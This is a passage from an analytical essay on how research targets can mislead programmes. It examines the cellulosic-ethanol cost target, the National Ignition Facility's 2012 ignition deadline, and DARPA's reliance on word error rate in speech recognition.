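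The pilot runs could meet the cost target without meeting every technical goal. Enzymes converted nearly 80 percent of the cellulose to glucose, below the 90 percent assumed in the 2011 design, but fermentation did better than planned. Allowing such trade-offs is one advantage of a cost target over a list of separate yields. NREL stated that the result depended on an assumed stover price. According to NREL (2016), its analysts were already shifting their attention from ethanol to hydrocarbon fuels in fiscal 2013.

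Companies were meanwhile building three full-sized stover plants, each with its own version of the technology. The American ethanol producer POET and the Dutch company DSM opened a plant in Emmetsburg, Iowa, in September 2014, designed to make 20 million gallons a year. The Spanish company Abengoa opened one in Hugoton, Kansas, a month later, designed for 25 million. DuPont followed in October 2015 with a 30-million-gallon plant in Nevada, Iowa.

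Hugoton stopped production within about fifteen months, as its parent company ran out of money. DuPont announced in November 2017 that it would sell its plant, which the German company Verbio later converted to make gas. POET-DSM ended commercial production at Emmetsburg in 2019.

None of the three plants published a full record of output, but an upper limit can be worked out from national figures. The United States produced roughly 10 million gallons of cellulosic ethanol in 2017, some of it from corn kernel fibre at ordinary ethanol mills. The two plants still open that year, both in Iowa, had a combined design capacity of 50 million gallons a year, so they ran at a fifth of capacity at most.

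The original mandate was not met either. For 2022, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the required volume from 16 billion gallons to 630 million, about 4 percent of the original. Almost all of that was gas from landfills and farm waste, which the agency had decided to count as cellulosic fuel.

An early plan for the department's biorefinery projects called for checking the cost model against the performance of the first plants by 2017. Outsiders cannot make that comparison properly because, as Klinger, Carpenter and colleagues note in *Pilot plant reliability metrics for grinding and fast pyrolysis of woody residues*, general lessons from these projects are available but detailed performance data are not.

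### The cost at half the design rate

The laboratory's own cost breakdown shows how much the uptime assumption mattered. About $1.07 of the $2.15 pays for stover, chemicals and other inputs bought only when the plant runs, minus income from surplus electricity. The other $1.08 pays for wages, maintenance, insurance, taxes and the return on $422 million of investment. These costs are about the same each year whether or not the plant runs, so they add more to the cost of each gallon when the plant makes fewer gallons. If f is the plant's output as a share of its design rate, the cost per gallon is roughly 1.07 + 1.08/f dollars.

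| Uptime | Output as a share of design | Running costs | Fixed and capital costs | Cost per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 100% | $1.07 | $1.08 | $2.15 |
| 90% | 94% | $1.07 | $1.16 | $2.23 |
| 48% | 50% | $1.07 | $2.17 | $3.24 |
| 24% | 25% | $1.07 | $4.34 | $5.41 |

At half its design rate, the plant would have to charge $3.24 per gallon, about 50 percent more than the target. The increase of $1.09 is more than four times the effect of a 25 percent error in the cost of the plant, which was the largest effect in the laboratory's sensitivity test. The estimate leaves out stover wasted when the plant stops and spending on repairs or new equipment, all of which would raise the price. But it also assumes that the owners never fix the problem in 30 years, which would make the estimate too high.

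A new plant could realistically have run at only half rate. Klinger and colleagues cite a 1985 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that new kinds of plants that process solids were running an average of only 49 percent of the time after one year. The study came out long before the department set its target. If the model had used that figure instead of 96 percent, the modelled cost for a plant's early period would have been about $3.19. The laboratory could have published this estimate next to the $2.15 without changing anything else in its model.

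### The Feedstock-Conversion Interface Consortium

In 2016 the Department of Energy held a workshop to find out why the first biorefineries ran so unreliably. According to the department's *Providing Innovative Solutions to Address Operational Challenges Faced by Biorefineries* (2019), the workshop found that the "#1 issue" was that the equipment for preparing the plant material and starting to break it down did not work consistently.

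The department responded with the Feedstock-Conversion Interface Consortium, a group of national laboratories that studied how variations in plant material affect the machines that process it. Its launch announcement, published as Biodiesel Magazine's *BETO launches new Feedstock-Conversion Interface Consortium* (2017), acknowledged that biorefineries had "suffered from failure to account for the complexity and variability of feedstock properties". The consortium aimed to move future plants towards 90 percent reliability, which was lower than the uptime on which the department had based its 2012 success.

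The consortium's experiments measured equipment performance that the cost model had assumed. Klinger and colleagues ran pine wood with different amounts of moisture and ash through a grinder and a reactor that turns wood into oil. The grinder reached only 31 to 48 percent of its rated throughput, and wetter wood overloaded it more often. The reactor reached 57 to 72 percent and stopped when wood or char blocked the equipment. Because the tests used wood in a different process, they do not give the reliability of a stover plant, but they show that the material fed into a machine can halve its output even when the machine works as its maker intended.

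The Department of Energy's *2019 Project Peer Review* (2020) put the programme's funding at a modest total of about $40 million over four fiscal years, or about 2 percent of the bioenergy portfolio under review. Biodiesel Magazine's *DOE releases Feedstock-Conversion Interface Consortium capstone report* (2025) lists more than 100 publications from the programme, along with software and other tools for industry.

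They came too late for the three stover plants, none of which had resumed commercial ethanol production by 2025. The volume officially counted as cellulosic fuel had by then grown to about a billion gallons a year, but it was still overwhelmingly gas from landfills and farms, which depends little on research into breaking down stover.

### Cheap oil, uncertain policy and first-plant trouble

Falling oil prices are the simplest alternative explanation for the plants' failure, but they don't fully explain it. The department had described its modelled ethanol as competitive with gasoline when crude oil cost $110 a barrel. Oil fell from above $100 in mid-2014 to below $50 by early 2015, just as the first plants were starting up. At that price, even a plant that ran perfectly would have needed subsidies. But a plant running at half rate would have needed them even at $110, since its ethanol would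 have cost about $4.90 for the same energy as a gallon of gasoline. Cheap oil also doesn't cause equipment failures such as jammed conveyors, so it cannot explain why the problems reported at the department's workshop were mainly with equipment.

Policy was a more serious obstacle. Cellulosic ethanol earned tradable credits under the federal mandate and, when Congress renewed it, a tax credit of $1.01 per gallon. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the mandate every year, and when POET-DSM stopped production, it blamed the agency's decisions. Uncertain subsidies could easily deter investors from building a fourth plant or repairing the first three. They explain less about the early years at Emmetsburg, where POET-DSM tried until late 2017 to get the first stage of the process to run reliably. The fuel shortage also partly caused the cuts, because the law required the agency to lower the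 mandate when too little fuel was available.

The RAND study supports a third explanation, that these were ordinary first-plant problems. If so, the nth-plant estimate may still be right, and the industry did not survive long enough to build its nth plant. The evidence cannot rule this out. But such problems are predictable, and the department had chosen a metric that excluded them. In 2011 Humbird and colleagues named lack of capital for first-of-a-kind projects as the main barrier to commercial production. They did not mention the risk that such plants might be unable to keep biomass flowing into the process, which would have given lenders a good reason to hold back.

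Klinger and colleagues say that the builders of early biorefineries often treated feeding and handling as secondary. It would be unfair to blame the target for the design of these plants, because the companies used their own processes and had their own engineers. Abengoa had run a demonstration plant in Spain before it built Hugoton. The government also paid for work outside the cost model. The Department of Energy had nearly $787 million of economic stimulus money for bioenergy projects, including pilot and demonstration plants meant to show that the steps worked together.

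The target was flawed because the department could meet it without learning whether a plant would run. The reported progress counts as inflated under the test set out at the start, because the figure was correct on its stated assumptions but no early plant could have achieved it. The department would probably have found the problem sooner if it had made hours of continuous operation on ordinary stover a second target. It is less clear that this would have saved the plants. In *An Overview of the Feedstock-Conversion Interface Consortium (FCIC)*, after several years of work on the problem, Wolfrum (2021) judged that trial and error had not solved it and that researchers still needed to understand the basic physics and chemistry of the material.

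## The National Ignition Campaign and the 2012 deadline

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses 192 laser beams to make hydrogen fuse. The beams enter a metal cylinder about a centimetre long, called a hohlraum, and heat its walls until they give off x-rays. The x-rays burn away the outside of a small capsule inside it. As that material flies outward, it drives the rest of the capsule inward, compressing a frozen layer of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen.

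The National Ignition Facility (NIF) cost $3.5 billion and opened in 2009, seven years late, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, funds it. The United States has not tested a weapon underground since September 1992. Confidence in the weapons now relies partly on computer models checked against experiments, according to Quintenz's *Inertial Fusion in NNSA* (2012).

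The first plans called for ignition, a fusion burn that sustains itself, by 2010. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, warned in 2005 that this goal carried substantial technical risk. The National Ignition Campaign, which joined Livermore with four other institutions, then committed to ignition by 30 September 2012. Its budget from fiscal 2006 to 2012 totaled about $2 billion.

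### What counted as ignition

When deuterium and tritium fuse, they release a neutron and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus. If the compressed fuel is dense enough to stop the alpha particles, their energy heats it further and causes more fusion. This alpha heating increases gradually, so the programme had to choose a threshold for ignition. It used the definition from a 1997 National Academy of Sciences review, which required a gain of at least 1, meaning that the fusion energy at least equals the laser energy delivered to the target.

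The NNSA's *Detailed Description of Key NIF Milestones for NNSA* translated the ignition goal into a yield of more than 4 × 10¹⁷ neutrons. At 17.6 million electronvolts per reaction, that is about 1.1 megajoules of fusion energy. By July 2012 the laser could deliver 1.82 megajoules, so a shot at full energy could have met the neutron target and still fallen well short of a gain of 1. The difference had no practical effect, because no shot during the campaign came close to the neutron target.

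Both versions leave out the electricity that runs the laser, roughly 300 megajoules per shot. A shot that just achieved ignition at 1.8 megajoules would return less than 1 percent of the energy drawn from the grid. This omission is reasonable for weapons research, which needs burning fuel to study and can tolerate an inefficient laser. The threshold also marks a physical change. In its *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that alpha heating would account for about 99 percent of a 1-megajoule yield.

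For a power station, the electricity left out of the gain calculation is essential. Livermore had promoted that use too, and according to Nuclear News (2013), its officials presented a plan in 2010 for a demonstration fusion reactor in the 2020s and a commercial one in the 2030s. A gain of 1 would have been a necessary step towards such a reactor but very weak evidence that one could pay for itself.

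### Planning research around a date

The NNSA managed the campaign much like a construction project. The Department of Energy's *FY 2011 Congressional Budget* describes a formal plan with many milestones, regular comparisons of completed work against cost and schedule, and quarterly reports to Congress. In *Initial Review of the National Ignition Campaign*, Koonin (2010), then the department's under secretary for science, called the schedule "very aggressive". A year later, according to *Physics Today*, he was frustrated that the managers were holding what was "first and foremost a research project" to a firm timetable.

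The campaign concentrated on one "point design", a detailed specification of the capsule, the hohlraum and the laser pulse. The capsule was plastic, with tests of beryllium and diamond capsules planned for later campaigns. The pulse began with a long stretch of low power, called the foot. *Encouraging Signs on the Path to Fusion*, in the magazine Physics, explains that a long, slow compression takes less energy than a short, fast one. A low foot also keeps the fuel cool and easy to compress, so in simulations it gave a high yield for the available laser energy. But it left the capsule vulnerable to instabilities, in which tiny surface flaws grow during the implosion until capsule material mixes with the fuel and cools it.

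The required gain and the deadline probably both encouraged this choice. Requiring a gain of 1 favoured the design with the highest predicted yield, even if a less ambitious one would have behaved more predictably. The deadline left little time to try other designs. The predictions came from models that researchers had tested in experiments with nearly a hundred times less energy, so the campaign was exposed to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

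Most of the shots were not full attempts at ignition. Between May 2011 and the end of the campaign, the team ran 126 target experiments, of which 33 used a frozen fuel layer. Many of the others used simpler targets to measure one part of the implosion at a time. Some capsules held gas instead of the frozen layer, which made it easier to study the shape of the implosion. Others had a cone through the side so that instruments could time the shocks from the laser pulse.

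These experiments produced a good deal of physics, but their main purpose was to tune the point design. When measurements disagreed with a simulation, the team adjusted the simulated x-ray drive until the two matched, then used the result to plan the next shots. Such adjustments took days to months, while correcting the underlying physics could take a year or more. In 2010 Koonin had judged this calibration "sound and necessary", given the schedule and the complexity of the work. The schedule therefore affected the kind of understanding the team looked for, even in experiments that did not attempt ignition.

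### The composite score and the missing yield

The campaign tracked its progress with the experimental ignition threshold factor, or ITFX. For a capsule with the standard amount of fuel, it is

ITFX = (Y/Y₀) × (d/0.07)^2.3

Y is the neutron yield without the boost from alpha heating, and Y₀ is the yield expected from an implosion good enough to ignite. The other measurement, d, is the fraction of neutrons that lose energy by scattering in the surrounding fuel, which rises as the fuel becomes more compressed. According to *Status and Plans of the National Ignition Campaign* (Lindl, Moses and colleagues, 2012), a score of 1 meant a 50 percent chance of producing more than 1 megajoule.

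Koonin preferred this score to an earlier one that combined four properties of the implosion, partly because people outside the field could understand it. The preferred score rose from less than 0.001 in the first shot with a frozen fuel layer, in September 2010, to about 0.08 in 2011 and 0.1 in 2012. The team could truthfully report a hundredfold improvement even though the score was still only a tenth of its target.

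| | Needed for ignition | Reached by September 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy | at least 1,100 kilojoules | about 2.5 kilojoules |
| ITFX | 1 | about 0.1 |
| Fuel areal density (density times thickness) | point-design value | 85% of that value |
| Pressure at the centre | 350 billion atmospheres | 140 billion atmospheres |

The fuel was compressing fairly well but producing far too little fusion. If d had reached 85 percent of its target, the second factor in the formula would have been about 0.69, so a score of 0.1 meant that the yield was only about 15 percent of what was needed.

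Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that the score understated recent progress. It had risen by only about 25 percent between September 2011 and March 2012, but the newer shots compressed the fuel better at a lower speed and with less laser power. The team hoped to use the spare power to raise the speed from about 300 to 370 kilometres per second. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) described a "mix cliff" above 300 kilometres per second, where capsule material entered the fuel and the yield dropped. The extra power was of little use until the mixing was solved, so the low score was a better guide than the laboratory's more hopeful interpretation.

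The best yield was less than 0.2 percent of the laser energy and about a twelfth of the 30 kilojoules required for an intermediate milestone on alpha heating. Simulations had predicted that the designs would ignite or at least show substantial alpha heating. Even after the team adjusted its models to match the measured shocks and capsule motion, the models predicted about five times the observed yield.

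When the campaign ended, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that it had met 84 of its 86 main milestones, and openly stated that the two it missed were alpha heating and ignition. The report was not false, but a 98 percent success rate is a poor measure of a programme that missed its central aim.

### What the reviews found

Before the main experiments began, *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that ignition on the first attempt was unlikely and that the NNSA had set up an outside review committee four years late, with limited independence. Optimism persisted into 2012. That March, Nature's *Laser fusion nears crucial milestone* (2012) quoted the facility's director, Ed Moses, as saying, "We have all the capability to make it happen in fiscal year 2012."

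Ten outside reviewers met the team on 31 May. Crandall, who summarized their individual reports for the NNSA, wrote that they considered ignition by the end of the year "highly unlikely". They praised the laser, the targets and the instruments, but were mainly concerned that simulations could not predict the results well enough to help choose the next experiments. The team planned to try thicker capsules and more laser power, an approach the reviewers called "semi-empirical" because it did not resolve the disagreement between models and measurements. The reviewers accepted the plan for the rest of 2012 but wanted a broader research programme if it failed.

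The reviewers delivered their final report in December. According to Nuclear News, they found that the team had met or nearly met each of its four main targets for the implosion (speed, shape, fuel entropy and mixing), but ignition required meeting all four in the same shot. They also concluded that some models of key processes were incomplete for the conditions inside the facility. There was too much uncertainty to predict whether the approach would ever work.

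Congress had required the NNSA to explain the failure. The agency's report that December, described in *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012), found that neutron yields were a factor of three to ten below the level needed to start alpha heating. The fuel had reached half the pressure required for ignition. The NNSA planned to spend only 40 percent of shots in 2013 on ignition and half on weapons research. It set a new date, the end of fiscal 2015, but Physics Today's *US government sets plan for National Ignition Facility* (2012) notes that this was a deadline for deciding whether ignition was possible, not for achieving it.

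The NNSA's administrator, Thomas D'Agostino, also presented the disagreement between models and experiments as proof that the facility had met one of its key goals, which was to find such discrepancies. A weapons laboratory does need to find them, but the campaign had committed itself to ignition and had no numeric target for how well its models should predict an experiment. As in the multitask model, effort had gone to ignition, which had a numeric target and a deadline.

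The National Research Council studied the facility in a wider review of fusion energy, *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013). Its committee did not believe that missing the 2012 deadline worsened the long-term technical prospects. It expected reconciling theory with experiment to take "significantly more than a year", according to Physics Today's *Inertial fusion energy gets a nod*.

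### A more stable implosion

The next large improvement came from giving up some compression. In the "high-foot" experiments, which Omar Hurricane and colleagues described in 2014, the laser delivered more power at the start of a shorter pulse. The stronger first shock heated the fuel, which made it harder to compress and lowered the design's maximum theoretical yield. But it also slowed the growth of surface flaws and reduced the amount of capsule material that mixed into the fuel.

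A shot in November 2013 released about 17 kilojoules, roughly seven times the campaign's best, and about half of that came from alpha heating. Using the composite score would probably not have led the campaign to reject this design, the high foot. Even without the half of the yield that came from alpha heating, the increase would outweigh a 40 percent drop in d. The high foot was unattractive mainly because, on paper, it was less likely to reach a gain of 1.

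These experiments also produced a new claim of energy gain, because the fuel released more energy than it had absorbed. Headlines called this a net gain, although the output was less than 1 percent of the laser energy. Nature's *Laser fusion experiment extracts net energy from fuel* made clear that this was still well short of ignition. Hurricane's comparison helped physicists because it separated how well the fuel burned from how much energy the hohlraum wasted. But outsiders can learn little from a reported gain unless the announcement states which energy input was used.

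Ignition took nine more years. According to the American Institute of Physics, the NNSA said in 2016 that the question was "if", not when, the facility could reach ignition in its existing configuration. Researchers changed the hohlraum and switched to diamond capsules, and in August 2021 a shot produced about 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy.

*Ignition Accomplished, NIF Looks to the Future*, in Optics and Photonics News, reports that on 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. The gain was 1.5 by the campaign's definition, but the energy released was only about 1 percent of the electricity that ran the laser. In April 2025 another shot delivered 2.08 megajoules and released 8.6, a gain of about 4, but the energy released was still only around 3 percent of the electricity used.

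### Did the deadline delay ignition or pay for it?

The main evidence that the deadline delayed understanding is how soon the high-foot design succeeded after the campaign ended. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had already mentioned a higher foot in its completion report as a possible way to reduce mixing. It also listed several direct tests of the suspected causes as future work, including measurements of how quickly flaws grew during the foot of the pulse. Without a deadline, the team might have made those measurements before spending two years tuning a single design.

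However, the high-foot team inherited much from the campaign, including a laser that had reached full power only in July 2012, about 60 diagnostic instruments and the failed shots that had revealed the mixing problem. The deadline also cannot directly explain most of the wait for ignition. The first shot with a frozen fuel layer came two years before the deadline and ignition came ten years after it, so even a completely wasted campaign would account for only about two of those twelve years. The deadline could have done more lasting damage by postponing work on diamond capsules, but they were difficult to make and an earlier start might not have helped much.

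The opposite argument is that a clear goal kept the facility funded long enough to succeed. The campaign's annual budget grew from $153 million in fiscal 2006 to $382 million in 2012, and a promise of ignition by a fixed date was easy to explain to Congress. The promise also hurt the project politically. In the week of the deadline, *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress* (Broad, 2012) described a project that had cost more than $5 billion and had not worked.

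Funding continued after the deadline passed. Quintenz gives a budget of $475 million for the NNSA's whole inertial fusion programme in 2012 and $448 million under the temporary budget for 2013. Those figures are weak evidence of how Congress judged the failure, because a temporary budget mostly continues existing spending. The facility then ran for another ten years with no fixed date for ignition, which is more telling. The goal may have helped to sustain it, but the deadline evidently was not necessary after 2012. Weapons research is another possible explanation, since Physics Today reported that Koonin already considered the facility highly valuable to the weapons programme even without ignition.

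On this evidence, the deadline probably set back the programme's understanding by a year or two, and probably helped its funding only until the deadline expired. Livermore's records of how it allocated shots would show whether managers turned down a higher foot or direct measurements of instability because of the date, or whether nobody seriously proposed them until the point design had failed. The best evidence on funding would be what appropriators said and did when they considered cuts, and whether they treated Livermore differently from the Omega laser in Rochester and the Z machine at Sandia, which the same NNSA office supported without a comparable promise of ignition by 2012.

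## Word error rate in US defense-funded speech recognition

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, used one metric for speech recognition for decades, the word error rate. This is the number of mistakes in a computer's transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said. DARPA kept asking for a lower rate, whereas the ignition campaign aimed at one result by one date. The rate fell a long way, but in 1996 three researchers argued that judging every idea by this number kept better ideas out of the field. A better method arrived around 2011, which makes it possible to test their claim.

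### Why DARPA wanted a score

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior manager at Bell Labs, published a letter complaining that most people in speech recognition behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He thought they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. Pierce had also led a 1966 report that harshly criticized machine translation. Hermansky and Morgan (2003) recalled in *Show What You Know* that the letter had an "extremely negative effect" because of Pierce's standing, though they thought many of his points were valid.

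The linguist Mark Liberman, who has lectured on the history of this period, blames the two documents for a gap in American funding for both fields from 1975 to 1986. The gap may have been shorter for speech. *Language Research at DARPA*, a 2006 presentation by agency programme manager Joseph Olive, includes a timeline showing spoken-language programmes from 1983.

Liberman credits the recovery to another DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, who in 1986 proposed what is now called the common task method. Teams train their systems on the same recordings for the same precisely defined task, and a neutral party scores the systems on recordings withheld from the teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, prepared shared data and did the scoring. One early collection, TIMIT, contained about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read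 ten sentences. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, Wayne judged his programme's success by recognition scores on such data.

Researchers disliked the scheme at first. Liberman reports that they compared it to being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested repeatedly. But groups that had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and some joined the evaluations without any DARPA money. A laboratory that read about a new technique could try it on the same recordings and see whether it helped.

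This method answered much of Pierce's complaint. A team could no longer impress a funder with a demonstration on sentences it had picked, and the agency could show its own sponsors that the systems were improving. The figures were also harder to inflate than the modelled cost of cellulosic ethanol, because an outside laboratory measured them. But the method only established whether a system had improved, and Pierce had also wanted researchers to find out why their systems worked.

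### How the error rate works

A program scores a transcript by lining it up with a correct human transcript, called the reference, in the way that requires the fewest changes. It then counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a doctor says, "Do not give her the second dose." The reference has seven words.

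| Transcript | Mistake | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Do not give her a second dose | 1 substitution | 1/7, or 14% |
| Do give her the second dose | 1 deletion | 1/7, or 14% |

The first transcript is harmless, while the second reverses the instruction. Both get the same score because word error rate weights every word equally. Equal weighting made scoring easy and left little to dispute, since nobody had to decide which words were important. It was also a reasonable approximation when systems got a third of the words wrong, because such transcripts were poor whichever words they missed. Which words a system gets wrong matters more as errors become rarer.

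Word error rate can exceed 100 percent because a system can insert any number of extra words. If someone says "stop" and the system writes "it's top", it has made one substitution and one insertion against a reference transcript of one word, so the error rate is 200 percent.

### Falling error rates and harder tests

DARPA began with fairly easy speech and moved to harder material as the systems improved. An early task used an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 words. Later ones used newspaper text read aloud, then broadcast news and telephone conversations between strangers. Regularly replacing these benchmarks, which were fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, made it harder for the field to spend years perfecting systems for one narrow kind of speech.

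| Speech | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read newspaper text | Good systems of the mid-1990s | about 7% |
| Telephone conversations | Good systems of the mid-1990s | about 43% |
| Telephone conversations, 2001 test | SRI system before new features | 25.6% |
| Telephone conversations, 2004 test | Later SRI system before new features | 20.3% |
| Telephone conversations, part of a 2000 test | Microsoft system of 2017 | 5.1% |

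These figures come from different recordings, so they do not form a single curve, and the last test is easier than some of the others. Still, no plausible difference between the tests would explain a fall from 43 to 5 percent. People remained much more accurate than machines for a long time. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even on clear recordings of someone reading aloud.

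Most progress before 2010 came from refining one method. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each representing part of a speech sound. It also used sets of bell curves, called Gaussian mixtures, to estimate how well each hundredth of a second of audio fitted each state. In a 2001 conference talk, *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, the engineer Steve Young observed that this framework had not changed significantly in about ten years, although its detailed techniques had become sophisticated and progress had been steady.

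*Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) describes more incremental work of the same kind, which produced real improvements. The researchers improved how the system learned its acoustic features, used more detailed Gaussian models, accounted for more of the neighbouring sounds and sped up the search for the best transcript.

### The argument for increasing error rates

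Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996), who had long worked on alternatives, argued in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* that incremental improvements might not be enough to greatly extend what speech recognition could do. Bourlard (1995) had already given the reasoning in a conference paper with the same title. Researchers had tuned the leading methods for years, he argued, so almost any sufficiently new approach would make an existing system worse at first. If the field accepted only changes that reduced the error rate, it would suppress the ideas it needed for the remaining problems. He described several cases in which higher error rates had eventually led to better systems, including one where the rate had risen to 130 percent.

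Hermansky and Morgan later expressed this mathematically, writing error as F(P), where P is the list of settings that define a system. Hill-climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that improve the score, works well if F has a single valley, but if F has several, it ends at the bottom of the nearest one. Reaching a deeper valley requires passing through settings with higher error rates.

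A hypothetical example shows why the timing of reviews matters. An established method has an error rate of 30 percent and improves by one percentage point a year. A new method starts at 36 percent and improves by three points a year. After two years the established method is still better, with an error rate of 28 percent against 30, so a funder who compares them annually and keeps only the better one will already have dropped the new method. The two are equal after three years, and after five the new method has an error rate of 21 percent against 25.

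There was a technical reason to expect such a handicap. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) pointed out in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that the standard models and the standard way of describing sound had developed together, so each was closely tuned to the other. Someone who invented a better description of sound had to test it inside a model designed for the old one. A poor word error rate could mean that the idea was bad or that the rest of the system did not suit it, and researchers could not tell which from the rate alone.

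Publication habits made the problem worse. Hermansky and Morgan complained that the hypothesis in speech papers was almost always that performance would improve. As reviewers and editors, they had rarely seen anyone submit a negative result without an accompanying success, and they suspected that researchers were censoring themselves. Other laboratories therefore could not learn where a method stopped working or which unsuccessful ideas might be worth retrying.

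The argument's obvious weakness is that bad ideas also raise the error rate. It gives a funder a reason not to reject a new method after one poor score, but no way to tell a method that needs five years from one that will never work. The researchers who made the argument also had a stake in it. Two of them, Hermansky and Morgan, acknowledged that the 1996 paper had focused largely on approaches that they and their co-author were proposing at the time.

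In *Emerging trends* (2017), Kenneth Church, a computational linguist then at IBM, complained more broadly that papers on language technology were reporting "better and better numbers, but less and less insight", and that the literature was becoming a giant leaderboard. He admired what Wayne had achieved and did not want to abandon evaluation, but he worried that a good score had become almost sufficient for publication, whether or not anyone could explain it. This is an experienced researcher's judgement about a period when public leaderboards had spread well beyond DARPA's programmes.

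### GALE and the threat to cut funding

DARPA tied money to scores more directly in GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation), a programme launched in 2005 to turn Arabic and Chinese speech and text into usable English. DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, the research institute SRI International and the contractor BBN Technologies. The agency would test the teams each year and could drop the worst performer or close the whole programme, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*.

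Olive, who managed GALE, put existing accuracy at 55 percent for translating text and 35 percent for translating speech. The minimum targets for the first year were 75 percent for text and 65 percent for speech, and the goal for the fifth year was 95 percent.

GALE also changed the score to take account of meaning. Editors corrected each machine translation until it meant the same as a human one, and the error rate was the number of edits divided by the number of words. Serious and trivial mistakes still counted equally. In Olive's example, a translation of a report about an assassination needed 11 edits in 33 words, which made it 67 percent accurate. The system had translated the name of the city, Baquba, as "penalty", and correcting that counted as one edit, the same as changing "the brothers" to "your brothers".

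The older metric, BLEU, compares a translation's wording with that of human translations. Olive called it a great research tool in the range from 20 to 50, but said it was insensitive to accuracy and favoured statistical systems. When a metric is useful only within a limited range, relying on it beyond that range is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Olive changed the metric before the translations improved that far.

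Scoring the final translation also affected the work on speech recognition. *DARPA/IPTO Final Report Option I/Phase III* (Makhoul, 2010), a report on GALE's third year by the leader of BBN's team, describes combining several recognizers using a modified word error rate that gave extra weight to deletions, which brought modest gains in translation. The transcript with the lowest ordinary error rate was evidently not always the best one to translate, and a programme that scored only transcripts would have given researchers little reason to find this out.

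In practice, DARPA was less rigid about its threat to cut teams. The first year's results largely met the targets, and DARPA kept all three teams but made later tests stricter. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reported that BBN met its goals for translating news in the first two years and received $13 million to continue. In the third year, its team passed all four targets for Arabic but only one of four for Chinese, although its results were the best of any team's. Makhoul found that Chinese was harder even for human translators, so strictly enforcing the targets would have penalized the team for the difficulty of the language. The team planned extra work on Chinese for the next phase.

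### Neural networks before 2011

Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between layers of simple units, offer a good test of the 1996 argument. Bourlard and Morgan, who helped make that argument, had championed them for years. Their 1990s survey, *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, describes systems in which a neural network replaced the Gaussian mixtures and estimated which speech sound each slice of audio contained, while the hidden Markov model stayed in place.

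Such ideas appear repeatedly in DARPA's programmes, so the metric did not simply shut them out. *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, a paper by Morgan, Ellis and colleagues at one of the agency's own workshops, described a network-based recognizer for broadcast news. From mid-2002 DARPA paid for a "Novel Approaches" project within EARS, its main speech-to-text programme of the time, and the researchers included all three people who wrote the 1996 paper.

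The project's networks examined up to half a second of sound, while standard systems described it in windows of 20 to 30 milliseconds. The team fed the networks' output into an existing recognizer alongside the usual measurements. On NIST's 2004 test of telephone conversations, this reduced the error rate from 20.3 to 18.3 percent. By GALE's third year, groups at Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI were using similar features in their systems.

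Networks therefore entered mainstream use as an addition to the old method. An addition can lower the error rate immediately, whereas a replacement has to compete with a system that researchers have already tuned. This pattern fits the 1996 argument, although adding networks to the old method may also have been the best use of the small ones that researchers could train at the time. Morgan and colleagues suspected that the old models were hiding part of the networks' benefit and wanted to replace those models as well.

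### The change after 2011

The decisive results came from industry. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011), all at Microsoft, reported that a network with many layers had reduced the error rate on a set of telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, a relative improvement of about a third. Both figures are for systems that made a single pass through the audio without adapting to the speaker, so a complete system of the time could do better than 27.4 percent.

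A year later, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

| Speech | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations, first test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Telephone conversations, second test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% |
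| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

Neural networks had lower error rates than the older method in every comparison, though the size of the improvement varied considerably. On the first test, the older method needed about 2,000 hours of training speech to reach an error rate of 18.6 percent, which the network had matched with 309 hours. By 2013 Seide was reporting a relative reduction in error rate of more than 40 percent from the conventional baseline, arguably the largest gain from any single technology in the field's history.

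The metric may not have caused the long wait. A shortage of data is a poor explanation, because the 309 hours of telephone speech came from a collection recorded mostly in the early 1990s. Limited computing power explains much more. In 2005 Morgan and colleagues got their best results when the network grew in proportion to the training data, so training time grew with the square of the data. Going from 23 hours of speech to 2,000, the range of their experiments, would have required about 7,500 times as much computing. They managed with a series of shortcuts on ordinary processors. Cheap graphics processors that researchers could program for such work became available only in the late 2000s, and the Microsoft group used them.

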